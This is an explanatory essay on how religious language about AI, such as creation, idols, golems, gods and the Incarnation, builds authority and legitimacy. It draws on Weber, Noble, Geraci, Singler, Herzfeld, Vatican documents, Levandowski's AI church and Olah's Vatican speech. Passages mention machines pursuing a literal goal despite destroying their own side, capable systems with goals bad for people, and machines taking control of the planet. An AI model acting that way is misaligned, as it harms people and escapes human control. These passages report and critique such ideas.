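# Religious framings of advanced AI, and how religious language builds authority for a technology

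## What a religious framing is and how it could confer authority

A religious framing of artificial intelligence (AI) describes the technology, or the people who make it, through religious ideas, which makes some conclusions seem more natural than others. Engineers, investors, clergy, critics and politicians all call machines creatures or idols, call forecasters prophets, and describe a coming superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field) as salvation or the end of the world. Some of these speakers belong to a religion and mean the words literally. Many do not, and may use them because they sincerely hold a belief that has no church, because the words help them think about right and wrong, or because doing so serves their own interests.

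A religious framing can steer a conclusion. In 2014 Elon Musk warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark quoted by Nadin (2017) in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*. Musk then compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and fails. A listener who accepts the comparison also accepts, without evidence, that AI developers are overconfident, because the summoner in such stories always is. Musk may still be right about the danger, but to make the same case in engineering terms he would have to explain which controls fail and why.

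### Four uses of religious language

Words like "god" and "creation" turn up in at least four kinds of talk about AI, and each kind needs different evidence.

Believers use religious framings of AI to do theology, starting from what their tradition teaches about God and human beings and asking where AI fits. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, describes two opposing answers. Some believers hold that humans should not presume to make something in their own likeness, while others see God's will at work when humans create AI. Judging between these views requires arguing about doctrine.

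Scholars also use religious language to draw analogies. Geraci and Robinson write that entrepreneurs and engineers who advocate a future of immortal minds uploaded into machines "have engaged in religious work". This description can be accurate even if the advocates reject it or are unaware of it, because it depends on how closely their work resembles religion.

Some technologists describe themselves in religious terms. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving-car engineer who had worked at Google and Uber, registered a tax-exempt religious organisation called Way of the Future, which aimed to improve society through "understanding and worship of the godhead".

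Opponents use religious language to accuse. Nadin, who quotes Levandowski's phrase, argues that human thought does not reduce to a Turing machine (the abstract model of step-by-step computation), a thesis one can dispute on technical grounds. But Nadin also calls the rival view a "theology of the machine" and an idolatry, and casts the early AI critics Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum as heretics before an inquisition. Nadin thereby also accuses people who hold the rival view of treating it as dogma and ignoring argument, which no theorem about computation could establish.

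The four can turn into one another. After a scholar writes that mind uploading is religious work, an opponent can repeat the claim as an insult, and a preacher can repeat it as a warning about a rival faith. This loses the scholar's original point that uploading resembles religious work.

### What counts as a religion

Whether any of this makes AI development "a religion" depends on the definition, and scholars of religion have never agreed on one. Kevin Schilbrack lays out the options in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*. Substantive definitions require belief in a special kind of reality. The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as "belief in spiritual beings". Later writers widened this to include impersonal orders such as karma or the Dao, partly because Tylor's wording excludes forms of Buddhism that have no gods.

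Functional definitions identify religion by what a set of practices does for people, without requiring a special reality such as a god, a spirit or an afterlife. For the sociologist Émile Durkheim, religion is whatever system of practices unites people into a single moral community. For the theologian Paul Tillich, it is whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Scholars using such definitions have counted Marxism, nationalism, capitalism and celebrity fandom as religions, and writers can add both white supremacy and anti-racism to the list. A start-up whose staff share a mission would pass Durkheim's test, and a researcher who arranges a whole life around preventing an AI catastrophe would pass Tillich's. Schilbrack points out that anyone who defines religion as the thing that holds groups together will find it in every society, and that this is "not a discovery but a product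 of one's definition". The functional test also excludes cases that most people would call religious. For Durkheim, a Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits is practising magic.

Some definitions of religion, such as that of the historian of religion Bruce Lincoln, require a community, practices and institutions, and also a discourse that claims a status beyond the human and the temporary. Groups devoted to advanced AI can easily have the first three, so whether they qualify as religious depends on their discourse. Describing AI as a godhead meets the discourse requirement, but a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 does not seem to, since events could prove it wrong by then. Heidelberg University's *AI and Religion* uses the label of religion cautiously, offering "Artificial Religion" as an openly heuristic name for the mix of stories, images and everyday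 habits that present AI as superhuman.

Calling a framing religious doesn't require any of these verdicts. Musk used the image of a demon, and that is enough reason to ask how the image affected his argument.

### Authority and legitimacy

Religious ideas have long been connected with power, and the standard account of that connection comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) asked why people obey their rulers and named three "inner justifications". Under traditional authority, people obey because custom has made obedience sacred, as they do under a patriarch. Under legal authority, they obey valid rules and the officials appointed under them. Charismatic authority rests on an "extraordinary and personal gift of grace", and people obey a prophet, a war leader or a demagogue because they believe in that person. Weber added that the pure types rarely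 occur. A pope, for example, has an ancient office and church law behind him, and may also have personal magnetism. Outside the church, he has no power to command but may still have moral authority, which is the standing to be heard on questions of right and wrong.

Charisma was a theological term before it was a sociological one, so the link between religious language and this type of authority is unlikely to be a coincidence. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the sociologist Talcott Parsons read charisma as whatever makes power legitimate by tying it to ultimate purposes. A founder who says that the company is building the last invention humanity will need is tying power to such a purpose, even without mentioning God. How well this works on employees is an empirical question, and Weber gives a reason for caution. Followers also want pay and honour, and Weber called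 the fear of losing these the "final and decisive basis" of a staff's solidarity with its ruler. An engineer who describes the work as a calling may be staying because of valuable shares in the company.

Customers, investors and legislators don't have to obey an AI company, but they do have to regard it as acceptable. Sociologists call this legitimacy. Most later research repeats the definition in Suchman (1995), *Managing Legitimacy*: a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of some social system. Suchman distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy rests on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy exists when people find an organisation easy to understand or take it for granted. People can find a company proper without liking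 it, and *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" from the definition because the word invites confusion with status and reputation.

Religious language could plausibly help with the moral form by presenting a commercial project as service to something higher. It might help as much with the cognitive form, because people have no settled category for a machine that converses, and a familiar story about makers and creatures gives them one.

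Deephouse and colleagues review evidence that most people and organisations will deal only with organisations they consider legitimate, and that legitimate organisations gain easier access to money and markets and face fewer questions. In studies of Toronto non-profits, those with endorsements and ties to other organisations had higher survival rates, though sound charities presumably also attract good endorsers more easily. Gaining legitimacy from being seen with a respected person or body is called legitimacy by association. The review also gives reason to doubt that religious language reliably confers legitimacy. In a model by Leigh Tost, one of its co-authors, people passively accept signs of legitimacy until somebody contests them, and then begin to judge actively. Many people contest what AI companies do, so a company that presents its work as sacred in the hope of reverence may get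 scrutiny instead.

### From speaker to grant

A speaker borrows a religious idea and applies it to AI before an audience. The audience may respond by believing a forecast, giving years of work or money, deferring to the speaker's judgement, or granting political permission to build, sell or restrict the technology. Musk, a famous entrepreneur, publicly described AI as a summoned demon. Any response from the public would be belief in the danger and perhaps support for controls on AI.

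A collection of quotations can prove that speakers borrow religious ideas, but not that the borrowing gives them authority. Proving that requires evidence that the audience granted a speaker more than it would have if the same speaker had made the same point in plain words. An investor who hears a founder promise a new heaven may put money in because of the revenue forecast on the next slide, and a churchgoer may defer to a bishop on AI because the bishop's argument is good. The borrowing can also backfire, as when a secular official hears talk of godheads and decides that the speaker is a crank. Accusers rely on this effect when they apply a religious idea to someone else, hoping that the audience will withdraw its trust.

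A religious framing does not have to be sincere to confer authority. A founder who doesn't believe the speech could raise as much money with it as one who does.

### The scholarship since 1964

Scholars have mostly studied the speakers and the ideas they borrow from religion. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living beings), took up the subject early, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He set aside absolutes such as omnipotence, which he took to express reverence more than fact, and compared limited cases. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers better from its own games, and Wiener asked whether a maker could play a real contest against such a creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. He called the inventor of a game-playing machine a "limited creator" and hoped that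 the machine would throw some light on the religious story, whereas most later writers wanted the religious story to throw light on the machine.

Wiener also used religious language to accuse people. His "gadget worshiper" is an engineer or manager who admires machines for their freedom from human limits and likes to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device with "a presumed objectivity". He charged those who use automation for personal profit or nuclear war with simony, the old sin of buying and selling church offices and the powers that go with them. The comparison identifies a wrong, the use of a great power for base ends, that a reader can recognise without believing in miracles. Wiener's tales of magic also make sense without that belief. Magic grants what you ask for and not what you meant, and a machine programmed to win a war game will likewise pursue victory even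 if its own side is destroyed, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. Readers can check Wiener's story against the mechanism he describes, whereas Musk gave no mechanism for his demon.

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and religion grew up together in the West over a thousand years, and that religious expectation inspired the advance of the useful arts. In a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011), he says he means this "literally and historically", not merely that technology resembles a religion. According to Scialabba's summary in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, medieval monks built watermills and clocks, and writers such as Hugh of St. Victor taught that the mechanical arts could help to restore the likeness to God that humanity lost with Adam. Noble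 traced this hope through Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to the American space programme and to AI, where one researcher called cyberspace "a Heavenly City".

The main objection is that Noble reverses cause and effect. Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, argues in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* that people wanted better tools anyway and justified them afterwards in whatever terms their culture respected. The horse collar and the spread of windmills came before Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century prophet whom Barnes treats as Noble's first major case. Barnes also complains that Noble never shows what share of engineers, funders or biologists connected their work with religion. Gerrie (2005), in *Techno-Eschatology*, similarly objects that Noble samples enthusiastic intellectuals, passes over religious critics of technology from Augustine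 to the Mennonites, and does not explain how the visions of a few became the faith of millions.

The critics are more convincing about motives, because quotations from inventors who were believers cannot show that belief produced the inventions. But Barnes's alternative also concerns authority, since it holds that late medieval thinkers interested in technology had to defend themselves against charges of irreligion and so argued that their work was godly. If that is right, they used religious language to gain permission for their work, whatever their original motives. Barnes also expected people in less religious times to stop justifying technology on religious-sounding grounds, but the way people talk about AI does not fit that expectation well.

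Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison easier to test by narrowing it to one tradition, apocalyptic belief, which holds that the present order will soon end and give way to a transformed world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and new bodies fit to live there. In the modern version, the heaven is virtual, and people reach it by copying their minds into machines. In a book with the same main title, Geraci (2010) pursues the theme through the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and connects such promises with the field's prestige and funding.

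Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studied the communities directly, many of them online. Her book *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Singler, 2025), which was already out in late 2024, sorts religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation. In a review, *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, Lemasters (2024) notes that Singler carefully presents each case as "a religious response to AI, not the religious response". Singler also covers people who consider themselves entirely secular, and finds that their visions of humanity's future draw on older theologies. In an interview with Brickell, *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she suggested a reason they overlook this influence: people take comfort in addressing the big questions while ignoring the religious answers, because they regard prayer and ritual as leftovers from an irrational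 past.

Singler's "entanglement" is a more modest idea than Noble's thesis because it does not require religion to have caused the technology. Fieldwork also supports it better than selected remarks by great men support his. In one place Singler goes further and writes that people absorb, sometimes unconsciously, an account of AI's power from the many images that sell it as all-powerful. Fieldwork can make this claim about the audience plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing people who saw such images with people who did not.

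## Creation: developers as makers, machines as creatures, idols or gods

People who call an AI developer a creator usually have a particular story in mind, and their conclusions depend heavily on which one. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in God's own image and puts them in charge of the other animals. Theologians call this teaching the imago Dei, Latin for "image of God". When speakers apply it to AI, the developer takes God's place and the machine takes ours. The comparison suggests that developers want to make something like themselves, that the result may have some dignity, and that it may disobey.

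Two other biblical stories concern things that people should not have made. In the story of Babel in Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, hoping to make a name for themselves, and God stops the work by confusing their speech. In Exodus 32, the Israelites get tired of waiting for Moses to come down from the mountain, so they hand over their gold earrings and Aaron makes them a calf to worship. The calf became the classic example of idolatry, giving a made thing the worship or trust owed to God. Applied to AI, the Babel story is mostly a criticism of the people who build it, and the calf story of those who use it.

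The golem comes from Jewish legend. In the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. Later storytellers described a clay figure that its maker brings to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews and has to remove the life-giving word when the golem runs wild. Computers also run on written symbols, and Wiener had that likeness in mind when he put the golem in the title of his book. Neither Rava nor Loew is a villain in these stories, and the Talmud introduces Rava's experiment with the remark that the righteous could create a world if they wished. A developer who took the legend seriously would keep a way to switch the machine off but could still build it.

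### Three readings of the image of God

Whether a machine could share the image of God depends on what that image is. Noreen Herzfeld, who trained in both computer science and theology, sorted theologians' answers into three groups in *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002). They treat the image as a capacity, a task or a relationship, and she argued that AI researchers had divided along similar lines.

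The capacity identified with the image of God is usually reason. Most Christian writers up to the Reformation tied the image to the intellect in some way. Herzfeld compares this view with symbolic AI, the early research programme that treated thought as manipulating symbols by rules. Both assume that intelligence belongs to an individual, whether or not the individual is using it. If so, a machine that really reasoned would have what was supposed to set humans apart. But tests could not prove that it reasoned, because this view separates the capacity from the behaviour that displays it.

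*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, relies on the same separation. It holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and a footnote adds that even a general AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". The note also gives other reasons, such as AI's lack of a body and a personal history. But a reader cannot check the footnote's claim, because no test result could overturn it.

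Gerhard von Rad, a German Old Testament scholar, interpreted the image of God as a task. Ancient kings put up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person, and von Rad argued that God places human beings on earth in the same way, as representatives who uphold God's rule. The Hebrew word for "image" can also mean a statue or an idol. A statue of a local ruler found in Syria in 1979 gave the idea some support, because its inscription uses the Aramaic form of the same word to refer to the statue.

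Herzfeld sees a counterpart to the view that the image of God is a task in machines that act as human deputies. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, for example, calculated 200 million moves a second rather than imitating a player's thinking. Herzfeld traces the fear of replacement to this view, since humans have something to lose if machines come to do the task better. She finds the view unsatisfying because she has a 93-year-old friend who can do very little any more but who, she believes, is still in the image of God. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* explains that theologians of disability make the same objection: if the image is a function, people who cannot perform it seem to have less of it.

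For the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, the image of God exists only in relationship, first with God and then between people, so nobody has it alone, even as an ability to relate to others. Barth pointed to the plural in "Let us make humankind" and to "male and female he created them". Herzfeld pairs this view with Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. The machine doesn't have to be good at anything in particular, and Turing noted that getting some sums wrong would help it pass.

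Barth set four conditions for a real encounter. Each party must look the other in the eye, recognising a distinct fellow being and being open in return. They must speak to and hear each other. They must help each other, and they must do it gladly, without coercion. When Herzfeld wrote, no program had come close to passing Turing's test. Chatbots have since passed versions of it, and one could easily have answered Rabbi Zeira. That meets the outward part of Barth's condition about speech, but he also required mutual understanding. Mutual, uncoerced help is a harder condition to meet, because a chatbot needs no help from its user and a company trained it to assist. Herzfeld thought a full encounter would require the machine to have self-consciousness and free will. Whether a model has any experiences at all is a separate dispute.

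Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how theologians, under pressure from evolutionary and cognitive science, moved from defining the image of God by human capacities towards defining it by task and relationship. Computers cannot have started this move, since the scholar Johannes Hehn proposed reading the image as a royal title in 1915. A sceptic could more plausibly say of recent work that theologians keep redefining the image to exclude whatever machines can do. Generative AI now imitates social behaviour as well as reasoning, and for that reason Istinatun and al-Haqqi (2026), in *Beyond Capacity-Based Imago Dei*, reassess all three models and propose one that combines relationship with purpose.

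Herzfeld found the relational reading reassuring, because people whose centre is in their relationships "need not fear replacement". This was easier to believe in 2002, but people can evidently now get from machines some of what they used to get from each other. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew research in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under thirty, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Herzfeld anticipated this, and called it idolatry to put relationship with our own artefacts in place of relationship with God and other people. In 2026 she was still advising churches to be cautious about AI tools, especially in ministry, according to The UpWords Podcast's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human* (2026).

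### Honour, duty and condemnation

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens by giving humanity a choice between raising a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. It is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope. Leo returns to Babel as a warning in paragraphs 7 to 10, but in paragraph 111 he writes that innovation can share in divine creation, which is very high praise for engineers in Christian terms. The two passages are compatible because both choices in the opening sentence are building projects, and Leo objects to only one kind. An AI company could quote paragraph 111, and its critics could quote the warning about Babel.

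*Antiqua et Nova* has the same two sides. Early on, the Vatican describes science and technology as part of a "collaboration of man and woman with God", and says that people who use their skill well glorify God. Near the end it warns that AI may become an idol. Some Christians go further on the favourable side. An essay published by AI and Faith calls humans "created co-creators" and argues that making AI seems to fall within the human mandate if it helps communities to flourish. Christopher Benek, a pastor and founding chair of the Christian Transhumanist Association (transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond present human limits), told the Guardian that AI can "participate in Christ's redemptive purposes", a remark quoted in ITPro's *Could you worship an AI god?*

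These writers agree that people can make things and that God made people. They disagree about whether AI developers are working under God or trying to take God's place. The creation story cannot settle this without facts about the project, such as what the machine is for, who benefits and who can stop it. A founder who says only "we are co-creators" claims an honour without showing that the project meets the condition attached to it.

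The same story can also give the maker duties. The Vatican quotes Pope Francis, who said that responsibility grows with power, and the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to "transfer responsibility from man to a machine". On this view, a company could not excuse a harmful decision by saying that the model made it. Product-liability lawyers reach the same conclusion without Genesis, but the religious version adds a reason for the maker to accept the duty when no law requires it. Unlike liability law, it also raises the question of what a maker might owe to the creature, though the answer depends on whether the creature can be harmed.

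The charge of idolatry mostly concerns the people who use AI. The Vatican argues that AI may be more tempting than the idols of Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. It also argues that people who treat AI as an "Other" greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, because human minds made AI out of human material. *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026), a post on the religion site Patheos, treats idolatry as a bigger worry than AI becoming sentient and rebelling. A secular reader can restate part of this as a warning about misplaced trust, but that leaves out the claim that worshipping a machine is wrong even when it gives good advice.

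That claim also fails to persuade people whose religion allows them to make sacred objects. In many Hindu traditions, an artisan carves or moulds an image of a deity, and priests perform prana pratishtha, a rite that invites the deity's living presence into it. Worshippers then bathe, dress and feed the image. At the end of some festivals, they bid the deity farewell and put the clay figure in a river. Some Hindu reformers, such as the Arya Samaj, reject the worship of images, but those who practise it believe a deity can be present in something people made. Because that presence comes through the rite and doesn't depend on intelligence, a computer far smarter than us would still be just a computer to them if nobody had consecrated it.

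### Machines described as gods

Anthony Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that AI would "effectively be a god", because people would have no other word for something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes the interview and dates the founding of his church, Way of the Future, to 2015. Harris (2017) reported for Wired that tax documents filed in May 2017 named Levandowski as the church's "Dean" and chief executive.

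Levandowski's church never had a building, rituals or gatherings, according to Futurism's *True Believer*. He began to close it in June 2020, and it dissolved at the end of the year, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. All its money, $175,172, went to the legal fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. Tax filings show the same balance as far back as 2017, so the church's publicity seems to have brought in no money in three years.

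Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that in November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival of his AI church and told Bloomberg that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeats the figure, but no membership list or meeting supports it. The stated aim had also become milder. According to CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023), Levandowski wants to help people understand AI and give more of them a say in how society uses it.

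Way of the Future appears in nearly every discussion of AI and religion, so its size matters. It is weak evidence that calling AI a god wins followers, but it does show that an engineer was willing to do so in official documents, and the unspent money makes a fund-raising scheme unlikely. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic convention, Wendland (2022) suggested that the founders might also have hoped to remind the god that they had built it and receive some gratitude in return. This is satire and not church doctrine, but it identifies an oddity in the scheme, which is that worshippers who had also made the god would outrank everyone else before it.

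The phrase "God-like AI" became prominent in April 2023, when Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, used it in a Financial Times essay. Unlike Levandowski, who imagined a god that would guide people, Hogarth was describing a system with the power of a god and no promise of goodwill. He argued that companies should slow down, cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept government oversight. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that such a system "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

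Near the end of his *FT* essay, Hogarth applies religious language to the optimists too, calling them "evangelists of God-like AI". He says he understands why people want to believe, because his sister died of a brain tumour that had no cure. This is kinder than most uses of the word "evangelist", but it still explains the optimists' view by their hopes, when they may also have reasons for thinking that AI will help to cure cancer.

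*ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) focuses more on how people would see a superintelligence than on what it would be. The paper pairs divine attributes with technical ones, matching unlimited power with superior computation, complete knowledge with access to vast amounts of data, and presence everywhere with the internet. Goodness and moral authority match less well, and Uyar says that a superintelligence "would not inherently possess moral authority". Uyar warns that people will grant it this authority anyway. They will trust a system that has ended a famine or prevented a war, give it more power because they trust it, and question it less as its power grows. Uyar then asks what the public would do if such a system named a hundred people to be killed tomorrow for the good of future generations.

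Uyar calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". It would be a theocracy because people would obey pronouncements that nobody could explain, and technocratic because scientific experts would stand between the machine and the public. As remedies, Uyar proposes teaching critical thinking, making AI systems transparent and, most importantly, preventing any one owner from monopolising the technology.

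The paper presents no survey or experiment on whether people would respond this way. Its everyday example is the calculator, whose multiplication nobody checks. But people trust calculators because they have proved reliable on questions with known answers, and hardly anyone reveres them. Excessive trust in machines could therefore be a serious problem even without religious feeling. The comparison with theocracy is more useful for understanding the experts who would explain a superintelligence to a government. People who interpret a god's will have often held more worldly power than anyone else in the temple, and these experts could be in a similar position.

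There are many reports of newer devotional groups, but most offer little evidence. Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026) lists Theta Noir and the Church of Molt beside Way of the Future as movements that worship AI. The Church of Molt, also known as Crustafarianism, came out of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks) that opened at the end of January 2026. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, reports that Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. That figure doesn't measure belief, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. A lobster-themed scripture on the site may be a joke by the agent's owner. Jacobs (2026), in *Spiralism*, describes another supposed sect, which grew up around chatbots that claimed to reveal secrets of the universe, and reports researchers' warnings about feedback loops in such conversations. None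 of these reports establishes how many people regularly worship a machine.

### "We are building a god"

A founder who says "we are building a god" makes several claims at once, and some are much better supported than others. Levandowski is a useful example because he stated most of them explicitly.

Levandowski's claim about power is the best supported, once he narrows it. According to Epstein's account of the interview, he told Wired that he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes. That leaves the claim that a machine could be far more capable than people. Programs overtook the best chess players in the 1990s and have since overtaken human experts at many other tasks, so it is reasonable to forecast a system that outperforms them at nearly everything. The forecast that it will be "a billion times smarter" is unreasonable because there is no scale of intelligence on which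 to measure such a ratio.

In 2023 Levandowski spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Models can answer questions on more subjects than any one person could, although they also make things up. But the God of the Bible knows people's thoughts without asking, whereas an AI system has information about someone's private life only if somebody collects it and gives it to the system. Uyar imagines a superintelligence with access to home appliances and body sensors. Companies and governments would have to choose to provide that access, and citizens could refuse it. An AI system could not be "everywhere" through the internet alone, since by the figures Uyar cites, only 5.35 billion people, about 66 per cent of the world, were using it in January 2024.

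Levandowski was careful about whether the machines would be good, saying that they would "maybe help us and guide us". Developers use imperfect methods to train models to behave well and to test whether they do, and a good result for today's model is little evidence that a much more capable successor will behave well. Greater intelligence is not evidence of goodness either, because a system can be very effective at reaching goals that are bad for people, and Hogarth's whole argument depends on that possibility.

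The church's website, quoted in *Ex-Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, promised a "peaceful and respectful transition" after which people would share control of the planet with machines. No measurement could show that a machine ought to be in charge. Among humans, knowing more does not give anyone the right to rule, which is why a surgeon still needs the patient's consent. Believers often say that God may command people because God made them. Applied to AI, that argument would let people command the machine, since people made it.

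A listener who accepts the word "god" because of evidence that a system is capable may also accept that it is good and should rule, without having heard a case for either. If a founder instead said plainly, "We are building something very capable, we hope it will be kind, and we think it should be in charge", most listeners would ask about the second and third parts.

### Many makers and an owner

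The founder's sentence also begins with "we", and here the comparison with Genesis fits badly, because Genesis has one maker, who creates by speaking, while a language model has an enormous number. Companies train it on text that millions of people wrote, pay workers to write and grade sample answers, and run it on chips that other companies designed and manufactured. The Vatican argues against worshipping AI partly on these grounds, describing it as "trained on human-generated material" and sustained by human labour. Founders who present themselves as creators also take credit for what many others supplied. Most of the writers whose work went into language models had no choice about contributing it, unlike the Israelites, who handed over their earrings knowing that Aaron would use them.

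God in Genesis also looks at what he has made and knows that it is good. In a passage that Herzfeld quotes, Turing allowed that engineers might build a machine that works but be unable to describe satisfactorily how it works, because their method was "largely experimental". Companies now train large models in much this way. They choose the data and the training method, then run tests to find out what they have made. In this respect the golem, which surprises its maker, is a better comparison than the creation in Genesis.

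The language of maker and creature also leaves out the owner. A company can copy its model, change its character overnight, charge for access to it or withdraw it, and people who relied on the model for guidance would have no say. If machines did take charge of the planet, much of the power would go to whoever controlled them, which is why Uyar ranks preventing monopoly above the other remedies. Because the language assumes a single maker, it gives little help in dividing blame. When a model causes harm, a court may have to apportion responsibility among the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it and the customer who ignored the warnings.

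## Incarnation: words, bodies and the status of the model

The Gospel of John begins with the Word, through whom God made everything, and soon adds that the Word "became flesh and dwelt among us". Christians believe that God the Word became a human being in Jesus Christ, and they call this the Incarnation. When people apply the idea to AI, they place something divine in the machine, or have it speak through the machine, rather than casting the developer as God. That changes what the audience might owe the machine. A creature may deserve kindness, but people who believe that God has come in person have to obey him. In the Gospels, the Father says of Jesus, "Listen to him!", and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* repeats this command when it explains why the Word became flesh.

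### What the doctrine requires

The Incarnation is the Christian doctrine that the eternal Son of God, whom John calls the Word, took on a human nature at a particular time without giving up his divine one. The early Church settled the details largely by rejecting alternatives. The Docetists held that Christ only seemed to be human, and the Church insisted that he had a real body. Apollinarius of Laodicea thought that the Word took the place of a soul in Jesus, and the Church replied that Jesus also had a human soul, with a mind that had to learn from experience. Arius taught that the Son "came to be from things that were not", which would make him a creature. The Council of Nicaea condemned Arius in 325 and declared the Son "begotten, not made". In 451 the Council of Chalcedon defined Christ as one person with two natures, divine and human, which neither blend nor separate, and most churches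 still use this formula.

Taking on a human nature also meant accepting limits. Paul writes that Christ "emptied himself", and Catholics teach that his human knowledge, like his body, was finite. Most comparisons between AI and God focus on greater power, so they leave out much of what the Incarnation involves. Mainstream Judaism and Islam reject the idea that God could become human.

Hindu traditions have a related idea, the avatar, from a Sanskrit word for descent. In the Bhagavad Gita, a dialogue between the god Krishna and the warrior Arjuna, Krishna is unborn and changeless but comes into the world in different ages to protect the good and restore righteousness. Sheth (2002), in *Hindu Avatāra and Christian Incarnation*, compared the two beliefs and traced many of their differences to the wider outlook of each religion. Christians think of history as a line towards one end, so Christ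 becomes human once and will return in the same body. Hindus think the world passes through cycles, so the god Vishnu comes repeatedly and usually gives up each body when its work is done.

Theologians in the traditions devoted to Vishnu hold that an avatar's body is real but cannot feel hunger or suffer, because it is made of a perfect "pure matter". They explain that the child Krishna cries for milk to let his foster mother experience a parent's love. Christians, by contrast, believe that Jesus was hungry when he seemed hungry, and that his real suffering and death helped to save them.

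An avatar doesn't have to be human. Vishnu comes as a fish, a boar and a creature half man and half lion, and there are avatars in the form of a mango tree and a stone. Vishnu can also enter a consecrated image so that people may worship him there. A computer would therefore look less out of place among avatars than in the Christian doctrine of the Incarnation. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that things without reason were unsuited to such a union with God, but that God's power extended even to them. Sheth infers that Aquinas did not absolutely rule out an inanimate object. In both religions, however, the deity decides to come, so engineers could not bring about an incarnation by making a computer more powerful.

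### A character made from human words

Christopher Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. On 25 May 2026 he spoke at the Vatican at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He said that AI models were not the cold robots of science fiction and were "made from us, from our words" (Olah, 2026, *Address by Christopher Olah*). He said he sometimes describes the work as "a little like bringing a fictional character to life", and that these characters now talk to people and have jobs.

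This way of talking has an ordinary technical basis. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. A model that does this well can continue a speech by almost any character, including a detective or a villain. Developers then train it further to speak reliably as one character, the helpful assistant. Olah's comparison describes that process quite well, and he added that choosing the character was a question for the humanities and religion as well as for computer scientists.

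Christopher Hale, who writes a Catholic newsletter about the pope, heard an echo of the opening of John's Gospel in the speech. Hale (2026) argued in *NYT* that speaking of words brought to life when discussing a commercial product at the Vatican "uses the language of the Incarnation". He added that such language has no sincere place in a Christian understanding of the world.

The setting makes the biblical echo easier to notice. The first citation in Leo XIV's encyclical is to a passage about "the mystery of the Word made flesh", and Hale reports that Olah grew up evangelical, so he probably knows the verse from John. But Hale allows that Olah "may not have meant the resonance", and nobody has shown that he did. Hale's phrase "words brought to life" also joins two separate remarks in the speech, one that words are the raw material and another that a character comes to life.

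Whatever Olah intended, a character of this kind does not fit the doctrine, because no one exists beforehand who then becomes Claude. Before training there are texts by millions of people and some developers' ideas about how an assistant should behave. Olah's "words" are things that people wrote, not a person like John's "Word". Even a player's avatar in a computer game is closer to an incarnation, because the player exists first and acts through the avatar. A literary equivalent of the Incarnation would be a novelist who enters the novel and lives there as one of its characters, whereas Olah describes a character who leaves the book.

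In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which Hale quotes, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences, "do not possess a body, do not feel joy or pain", and lack a moral conscience. According to the summary in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, he accepts that they can imitate language and simulate empathy, but not that they understand what they produce. Olah had proposed withdrawing from the launch over the encyclical's position on AI consciousness. He told the audience there that his research team kept finding states inside the models that "functionally mirror" emotions, from joy to grief, and said he did not know what this meant.

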